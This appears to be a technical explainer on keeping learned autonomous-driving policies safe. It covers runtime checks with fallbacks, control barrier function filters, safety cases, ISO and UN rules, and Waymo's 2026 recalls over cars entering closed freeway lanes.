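On average, Pek and Althoff's software needed 20 milliseconds to compute the occupancies and 16 to plan the fallback. *SanDRA* also computes fallbacks in parallel. SaGe-MP does most of the work before the drive by verifying a library of trajectories.

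### Why safety rests on the check and the fallback

The proof is by induction over the cycles and doesn't depend on the quality of the planner. At first the car is stationary, and its fallback is to stay there. In any later cycle, the car is following a trajectory that passed the check and ends in a fallback. If the next proposal passes, the car has a new safe trajectory, and if it fails, the old one is still valid because the check already allowed for everything other road users could legally do in the meantime.

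Pek and Althoff tested this with a malicious planner, which chose random speeds and swung the steering from side to side. The planner drove a BMW towards a foam dummy car at up to about 10 metres per second, and the fallback stopped the BMW directly in front of the dummy. The car stayed safe in all 127 of the team's driving experiments. In a related study, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), the car executed only safe trajectories even with a planner that had no information about other traffic.

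The argument has several premises:

- The car starts in a safe state with a valid fallback.
- The sensors detect every relevant road user as soon as it comes into view, and measurement errors stay within the assumed limits.
- Other road users stay inside their predicted occupancies.
- The car can follow the fallback with its actual brakes and tyres on the actual road.
- The fallback ends where the car can safely remain.
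- The checking software is correct, finishes in time and has the final say over steering and brakes.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) states only two assumptions for a similar method: that the vehicle starts in a safe state, and that the predicted sets are either exact or too large. The second implicitly includes most of the other premises. For example, if the sensors miss a cyclist and a set leaves the cyclist out, that set is too small.

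### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures safety with a single number, h, which engineers define so that every state with h ≥ 0 is safe. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) gives the general definition. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking when it reaches zero. Among the allowed actions, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's, by minimising ½‖u − u_planner‖², as *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes. A proposal that already satisfies the inequality passes unchanged.

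For a car driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance s, the natural margin is the room that would be left if it started braking now. If the car can brake at b, then h = s − v²/(2b). With an acceleration of a, the margin changes at the rate dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b). Choosing α(h) = ch, with a constant c, turns the condition into

a ≤ b(ch/v − 1).

Let v be 15 metres per second, b 4 metres per second squared and c 0.5 per second. At 60 metres from the obstacle, the margin is 31.9 metres and the car may still accelerate at up to 0.25 metres per second squared. At 40 metres, the margin is 11.9 metres and the car must brake at 2.4 or more. If the planner proposes braking at 1, the filter raises this to 2.4. At 28.1 metres, the margin is zero and the car must brake at the full 4. Braking at b keeps h constant, so at least one action is always allowed. Doubling c would reduce the required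 braking at 40 metres to 0.8, because a larger c lets the car use up its margin sooner.

All of this depends on b. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, had already studied what happens when the model of the system is slightly wrong. Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested a larger error with simulated race cars. Their filter works in discrete steps and requires

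h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γ h(now).

The car must keep at least 92% of its margin from one step to the next when γ = 0.08, but only 45% when γ = 0.55.

A learned racing policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter and in none with the filter at either a permissive setting (γ = 0.55) or a cautious one. The researchers then lowered the track's friction from 1.05 to 0.6 while the filter still assumed the original value. The policy crashed in 10 of 60 laps with the permissive setting and in none with the cautious one. On the normal track, the extra caution added about one second to a 30-second lap. The wider margin compensated for the wrong friction value in this test, but no proof establishes how wide the margin must be when the model is wrong.

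Borquez and Fisac also tried a filter that becomes more cautious when the policy's observations look unfamiliar. It too completed every slippery lap, and was half a second faster than the cautious filter, but it could not detect the low friction. It slowed the car at sharp corners because their shape was new to the policy, and those corners happened to be where the lack of grip was dangerous.

A filter can also leave the car stuck. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) explains that a filter may create new resting points that the original controller didn't have, some of them stable. If a planner kept proposing to drive straight at the barrel, the filter would keep the car stopped there indefinitely.

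### Filters for diffusion policies

When a filter changes an action, it also changes what the policy observes next. If the filter moves the car half a metre sideways, the policy may encounter views that are rare in the recordings of human drivers, who had no such filter. Errors can then compound as they do in ordinary imitation learning. Even if the filter prevents every collision, the car may not reach its destination.

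In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) designed a filter for diffusion policies that avoids this problem by changing only the speed. They tested it on robot arms working next to people. The policy generates a sequence of actions, which the filter converts into a smooth path. Up to a thousand times a second, the filter computes where the person could move and checks whether the arm could continue briefly and still stop in time without leaving its path. The arm continues if the check passes and otherwise carries out the last stop that passed. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow or stationary arm doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs.

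In one task, the arm had to put red blocks into a box while a person took away the green ones. The table shows the results of 30 attempts with each method.

| Method | Task completed |
|---|---|
| Diffusion policy without a filter | 77% |
| With the path-consistent filter | 80% |
| With a control barrier function | 43% |

Without a filter, the arm violated the safety limits in 67% of time steps, and no attempt was safe throughout. With the path-consistent filter, it never violated them. The control barrier function often pushed the arm away from the person and into positions outside the training data, from which the policy struggled to recover.

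The difference was even larger in simulation, where a sphere moved across the table. Across three tasks, the arm succeeded in 69% of attempts with the path-consistent filter and in 4% with the control barrier function. This barrier function seems poorly suited to the tasks, given how rarely the arm succeeded with it, so the gap may differ with other filters.

The method doesn't transfer directly to cars. A robot arm that stops along its path is normally safe, but a car that stops halfway through passing the cyclist is stationary in the opposite lane. Slowing down can also make a safe path unsafe. At 10 metres per second, the pass takes 6 seconds instead of 3, so the car is in the opposite lane for longer. Leaving out the car's speed also causes problems, as VaVAM's failures at highway speeds showed.

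### How Waymo and NVIDIA arrange the check

Waymo describes its independent onboard validation layer as "a separate, AI-based safety system". The layer uses techniques including reinforcement learning to check plans against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a hard backstop if a plan breaks a limit or risks a collision.

Because part of this layer is learned, the simple argument for a runtime check doesn't automatically apply to it. If the learned part can only add reasons to reject a plan, and fixed rules make the final decision, engineers can still try to prove that no approved plan breaks those rules. If the learned part can also approve a plan that the rules would reject, the proof fails. It isn't clear from Waymo's descriptions which design it uses or how separate the layer is from the planner. The World Decoder in Waymo's foundation model produces both trajectories and signals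 for validating them, so an error there could affect both a plan and its check. The descriptions also don't include how often the layer intervenes.

In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA runs two systems in parallel: an end-to-end stack for the main driving and a classical stack for redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA describes the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions". In a diagram by NVIDIA (2025), either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan goes to the vehicle's controls. The CLA's system is level 2 driver assistance, so a human driver supervises it and is the last fallback.

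In September 2026, Matt Cragun, a product director at NVIDIA, described an arbitration layer that evaluates trajectories from the classical and reasoning stacks in real time and selects one, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored Japanese report on an industry summit. At the same event, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said that combining rules for safety limits with end-to-end AI for judging situations had become the mainstream approach.

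An arbitration layer protects the car only if a failed safety check vetoes a plan, however well the plan scores on comfort and progress. In a simulation described in *AutoAgent0* (2026), animals cross the road in front of the car. A monitor based on RSS requested braking, but the arbitration layer chose the learned plan, which had a higher score, and later braking did not prevent collisions. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) builds in a veto by requiring every candidate behaviour to supply a fallback as well as a plan. A verifier then checks the fallback against worst-case predictions. The public descriptions of NVIDIA's arbitration don't specify how it handles a failed safety check.

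### When both miss the same cyclist

A check that uses the planner's object list will approve a path through a cyclist who isn't on the list. Even a brief gap in perception can cause a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The controller treated the vehicle as newly detected when it reappeared, and braking started 0.6 seconds late on average.

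A runtime check benefits from perception that is separate from the planner's. NVIDIA's classical stack has its own perception software, which NVIDIA describes as safety-certified. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, go further and give the check its own small computer and its own lidar, mounted low on the front of the car. The main system sends the check only the planned path. The check calculates the area the car's body will sweep along that path, looks for obstacles there, and brakes if necessary.

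In simulated crossings, this system braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions, or 76%. It missed the other quarter even though the main system's perception played no part. Some failures can also affect both systems at once. Thick fog can blind both lidars, and if the main system sends the check one path but drives another, the check monitors the wrong part of the road.

### Needless braking

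A runtime check that brakes for no reason can cause a rear-end collision. Real emergencies are rare, so even a check with a small error rate produces mostly false alarms. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 means 3.6 false alarms an hour.

Pek and Althoff measured how often their check would intervene by applying it to recordings of four 17-kilometre drives by a human in and around Munich. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. The researchers examined each one and judged 47 justified:

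- In 26, the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead.
- In 18, the system was too uncertain about its surroundings.
- In 3, a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road.

Of the 101 interventions, 54 were judged to be false alarms. In 33 of these, the check lacked right-of-way rules and assumed, for example, that an oncoming vehicle might turn across the car's path. Numerical errors caused another 14, and a vehicle leaving the mapped area caused 7. A passenger might also consider the 18 cases of uncertainty needless, which would raise the total to 72. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. Human drivers often follow too closely, so a planner trained to imitate them could also trigger many of the justified interventions.

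Tests of other monitors use different units. *LSRE* (2025) tests a learned detector of risky situations, and *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tests a monitor that anticipates conflicts between road users' intentions.

| Check | Test | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pek and Althoff | 23 minutes of recorded driving | 0.9% of checks |
| Pan and colleagues | simulated crossings | 1.12% |
| *LSRE* | 30 minutes of simulated normal driving | 8.29% of frames, 0.98% after smoothing |
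| *Gating Before Commitment* | 6 minutes of urban recordings | 0.34 a minute |
| *Gating Before Commitment* | 8 minutes of highway recordings, outside its domain | 7.5 a minute |

The urban rate of 0.34 alarms per minute is based on only two alarms. On the highway, the same monitor raised an alarm every 8 seconds, so a runtime check can need its own operational design domain. All these rates are far too high for a system that brakes hard at every alarm.

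Smoothing, which ignores alarms that don't persist, reduces the false alarm rate but delays real interventions. In another encounter in *AutoAgent0*, a monitor needed three consecutive warnings before it could act. The warnings never reached three in a row, and the car hit a pedestrian.

The check can also use more information to rule out false alarms. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safety layer uses lane information from the learned system to recognise that a falsely detected obstacle lies outside the car's lane. The safety layer then often releases the accelerator instead of making an emergency stop. This makes the check less independent of the learned system, so engineers have to limit which learned information it may use to dismiss a hazard.

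### Nowhere safe to stop

Stopping is often an acceptable fallback for a slow car in a city. On a freeway at 30 metres per second, braking at 4 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and leaves the car stationary in a live lane. A driver who arrives at the same speed, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. If a crest hides the stopped car until the last 100 metres, that driver hits it at about 15 metres per second (56 km/h). The ego vehicle's proof could still hold, because it covers only crashes that it causes while others drive legally.

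Reaching the hard shoulder would be better, but the car may have to cross other lanes first. The check can't treat a gap in those lanes as available if other drivers could legally close it.

The fallback doesn't have to end in a stop. Pek and Althoff also count a moving car as safe if it keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, calculated much as in RSS. If the planner makes one bad proposal on a freeway, the car can drop back, follow the vehicle ahead and wait for a better proposal. This doesn't help when the sensors or the computer fail, because following another vehicle requires both.

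### Predictions that leave no room

The longer a fallback takes, the further ahead the check has to predict, and the more of the road other vehicles could occupy. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) warns that very comfortable fallbacks therefore make a car overcautious, and uses braking at 4 metres per second squared as a compromise. From 15 metres per second, such a stop takes 3.75 seconds, in which time the oncoming car in the cyclist scene could travel between 14 and 71 metres. A gentler stop at 2 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds, and the oncoming car could travel up to 146 metres.

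If the prediction allows the cyclist to turn left at any moment, the cyclist's possible positions soon cover both lanes. Once the ego vehicle is close behind at 15 metres per second, it has no fallback that avoids all of them, so the check never lets it pass, even when the opposite lane is empty. The ego vehicle follows at 5 metres per second until the cyclist turns off or the road widens.

Engineers can shrink the sets by assuming more about how people behave, for instance that cyclists signal before turning left and drivers respect right of way. Assuming that drivers respect right of way would probably have eliminated most of the false alarms in Pek and Althoff's test. But the check then doesn't cover people who break these assumptions. Pek and Althoff's prediction method can drop an assumption for a road user who has already violated it, but a cyclist who turns without signalling may leave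 the car too little time to react.

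## Safety cases, regulation and software updates

Proofs, simulations, road miles and runtime checks each cover part of what a driving policy has to do. Before release, the developer has to argue that together they are enough to show the system is safe. The developer makes this argument in a safety case, a document that divides a claim about the system into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each.

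### A safety case for lane closures

Five subclaims could support the claim that, on the freeways in its operational design domain, the ego vehicle does not drive in a lane closed for construction.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The specification covers the closures that road crews set up | Road agencies' manuals, records of past closures | Improvised layouts |
| 2. The vehicle recognises a closure in time (weakest link) | Miss rate at recorded closures kept out of training | Few examples at night or in rain |
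| 3. The planner stays out of a recognised closure, even when it has another hazard to avoid | Closed-loop simulation, track tests | Combinations of hazards that nobody simulated |
| 4. A runtime check rejects any trajectory into a recognised closure | Proof that no accepted trajectory crosses the boundary | The proof assumes the boundary is in the right place |
| 5. A vehicle that enters anyway slows down and leaves safely | Track tests, drills with remote staff | The vehicle may not know where it is |

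Subclaim 2 is the weakest link because subclaims 3 and 4 cover only closures that the vehicle has recognised. Suppose the vehicle misses one closure in 500, every missed closure lies in its path, and the planner mishandles one in 200 of those it recognises. Without a runtime check, the vehicle enters about 0.7% of closures. A perfect check would catch all the planner's errors and reduce this to 0.2%. A fleet that meets 1,000 closures a week would still enter about two of them, and further work on the planner or the check would not lower that number.

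A second source of information would help more. Road agencies know about planned closures and could notify connected vehicles of them, so the vehicles would stay out even if their cameras missed the cones. A false message would only cause a detour. These notices would not cover closures that crews set up after a crash.

The safety case should also state what evidence would overturn it. If it predicts that cars will enter freeway closures twice a week and five do so in one night, the company has to withdraw the claim and keep the cars off the freeway until engineers know why.

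### Whether safety cases help

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead look for ways it could cause harm. In a well-known earlier case, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its recent safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the people responsible for the safety case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could easily make the same assumption.

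Defenders of safety cases point to another disaster, on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended safety cases because complying with detailed rules had not made operators examine the hazards of their own installations. Learned driving policies don't even have a settled body of detailed rules to comply with. A written safety case also lets outsiders challenge the argument. For example, anyone who reads the table above can ask how many of the recorded closures were at night. But this only helps if someone outside the development team reads the case and has the power to reject it.

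### Tracing a requirement to a part of the design

Four engineering standards describe what such an argument should contain. ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers faults, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in the situation and how easily people could control it. They derive safety requirements from the hazards, trace each requirement to the component that implements it, and test that component. The control rating depends heavily on the driver, which a robotaxi doesn't have.

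ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs without any fault. For example, a perception network may miss cones at night because it was never good enough at detecting them, even though every component works as designed. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the number of known and unknown dangerous scenarios. Since nobody can list the unknown ones, developers have to argue that few remain.

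ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to AI components. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the component and for its training and test data, argue that the component meets its requirements, and monitor it after release. UL 4600, first published in 2020 for vehicles without a human driver, requires an independently assessed safety case for the whole system, including its maintenance. It lists topics that the case must address but sets no maximum crash rate. It also requires developers to define indicators that show when an assumption in the case no longer holds.

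Requirements tracing is the part of ISO 26262 that a learned policy fits worst. In a rule-based planner, engineers can trace "stay out of a lane closed by cones" to a condition in the code, and from there to a test. They cannot trace it to a specific group of weights in a network, and retraining can change all the weights.

Code coverage is uninformative for networks for a similar reason. ISO 26262 recommends measuring how much of the software the tests have exercised, but a network's software consists mostly of multiplications and additions, and a single image can exercise nearly all of it. Two networks of the same design would get the same coverage score even if only one had been trained with lane closures.

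Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers can instead trace the requirement to the recordings that contain closures, the labels, and the tests. This helps when a gap in the data explains a failure. It is weaker than tracing to code because it shows only that the network received examples of closures, not that it learned to avoid them. Alternatively, engineers can assign the requirement to a rule-based runtime check and trace it to that check's code.

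### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises. It has four main parts:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, which auditors examine. For lane closures, they could ask who decides to take cars off the freeway, and how fast.
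- The manufacturer tests the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and has to show that the methods are credible.
- A safety case sets out structured evidence that the system can perform the whole driving task without unreasonable risk.
- After release, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles and reports what it finds.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment proposed two weeks before the vote added that manufacturers should document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools. For example, a company whose simulator cannot render wet traffic cones at night would have to document that limit, and an assessor could then ask what other evidence covers driving on wet nights.

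The second set, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. It enters into force for every party to the underlying agreement that does not object or opt out, under the procedure quoted in a United Nations notice (2026). The Global Technical Regulation is not binding in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

Much still depends on interpretation, because two authorities can disagree about which risks are unreasonable. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes guidance on how to read the requirements and what evidence to expect, but this guidance was still a draft in the spring. GlobalAutoRegs records that the first workshop on applying the rules took place on 15 October.

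### Approval, self-certification and recalls

The United States does not approve vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which includes a test of an automated system's driving skill. The regulator, NHTSA, can act when a safety defect appears, and the manufacturer must then recall the product and report the defect. For a robotaxi, a recall is usually a software update that the company sends to its own cars.

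States decide who may drive on their roads. Until 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, so after a series of incidents with Cruise's robotaxis in August 2023, it had to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet. New rules of 28 April 2026 allow the DMV to limit how many vehicles a company operates, or the roads, weather or hours in which they drive (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has dealt with the problem.

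The same rules require a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a driver before it can test an ordinary car without one. Human drivers in Waymo's benchmark would have about 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, so a record with no injury crashes does not distinguish a good policy from a fairly bad one.

China requires approval before sale. Its existing general requirements for automated driving systems are only a recommended standard, but its industry ministry is preparing a mandatory national standard.

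An approval authority can question a safety case before the public is exposed to the vehicle, while a recall responds to problems that have already occurred. But approval covers the vehicle only as it was when approved. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, therefore requires manufacturers to assess whether each software update affects an approved system. Under either regime, someone has to judge whether new software is at least as safe as the old.

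### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo had to make that judgement several times in 2026. On 11 April, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of planned closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided on a recall. This account comes from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA that covers 3,871 driving systems.

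Waymo describes two faults, which could occur separately or together. The system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway (subclaim 3 in the table), or it failed to recognise the construction zone (subclaim 2). The filing does not attribute either fault to a learned planner, and the space for describing the cause is empty. Waymo's system has many learned parts, but a priority set by hand could just as well produce the first fault.

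Waymo amended the filing on 2 July to describe the remedy. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more appropriate priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned zones better and to use remote staff more if a car enters one. It began updating cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

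Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. Its later recall documents list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In one case, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused its freeway rides in other states too.

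On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the software update for the second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). It was still working on the remedy for closed lanes, and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. By 30 November there was still no final remedy, and the cars stayed off the freeways.

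The eleven later incidents show that the June update did not solve the problem. The June filing lists thirteen incidents in April and May, but nobody outside Waymo can compare the two numbers without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period. The fleet had also grown, and the November recalls include a newer generation of the driving system. The update may have prevented most entries and still left eleven, or it may have made no difference.

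Taking the cars off the freeway works immediately, regardless of how well any network has learned. The company took a similar step when its cars slowed but did not always stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. According to an NHTSA letter on that recall, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps before it had a fix. The agency still required it to describe the actual remedy. Narrowing the operational design domain means the safety case covers fewer roads, and it moves trips onto city streets, which have their own risks.

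### Showing that an update works

An update can also create a fault, as Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) documents. A long-standing feature made the company's cars avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus with flashing red lights as an obstruction, and the car drove on. Testing only the changed part could easily have missed the fault, because the feature itself had not changed. Waymo does not say whether the new prediction method was learned.

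The first known event was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then passed it. Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls "successful validation". Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a year later, NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

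Neither argument is conclusive. The period after the fix is much longer than the one before it, so it could contain most of the incidents even if the rate had fallen. School closures for part of the year also make the periods harder to compare. Citations are a poor measure because they depend on somebody seeing the car. The event of 22 September did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring.

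For better evidence, engineers can reconstruct each known failure in simulation and run the old software first. If the old version does not enter the closed lane, the simulation has left out whatever caused the failure, and a pass by the new version does not show that the update fixed it. If the old version does enter the lane, engineers can test the new version on that incident and on variants the developers have not seen, with different cone spacing, lighting and traffic.

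The next step is to estimate how often the cars enter closures on the road, which requires a count of closures as well as a count of entries. Road agencies' records can supply the count of closures. The cars' own records are not enough, because a car that fails to recognise a closure will not record that it passed one. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 closures without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the car enters fewer than 0.1% of closures. Several cars meeting the same row of cones on one night provide little more evidence than one car.

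Engineers can find new faults by running the old and new versions of the software on the same scenarios and checking each scenario where the result changed. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 60. Failures have fallen by 40%, but the new version may have fixed 90 and introduced 50. People should examine all 50, since one of them may involve the car passing a stopped school bus.

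Engineers can sometimes prove that a change to a simple rule is harmless. If they raise the reserve in the overtaking rule from 2 to 3 seconds, the required gap grows from 150 to 180 metres. The new rule still prohibits every pass that the old one did, and the decision changes only for gaps between 150 and 180 metres. Retraining a network offers no such guarantee, so engineers have to compare the old and new versions even in scenarios that seem unrelated to the repair.

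Engineers can also use the repair to work out which side effects to test for. Waymo's June software slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. If the software mistakes a few stray cones on the shoulder for a closure, the car brakes needlessly in fast traffic. If construction zones now take priority over other hazards, engineers need to test how the vehicle handles a stalled car beside a closure. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking and what triggered it, but only for vehicles on testing permits.

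Finally, a company can give the update to part of the fleet first and decide in advance which results would halt the rollout. This catches large new faults quickly, but confirming that a repair worked takes longer. In the earlier example without a runtime check, the old software enters 0.7% of closures and the fleet meets 1,000 a week. If 5% of the cars get the new version, they meet 50 closures a week and need almost nine weeks without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the new version enters a smaller share. Waymo resumed freeway driving nine days after it began the June update, so it must have relied mainly on other evidence, which the filing does not describe. When Waymo asks California to lift the freeway ban, the DMV could request that evidence, along with the number of closures the cars have passed and a list of scenarios where the new software does worse.
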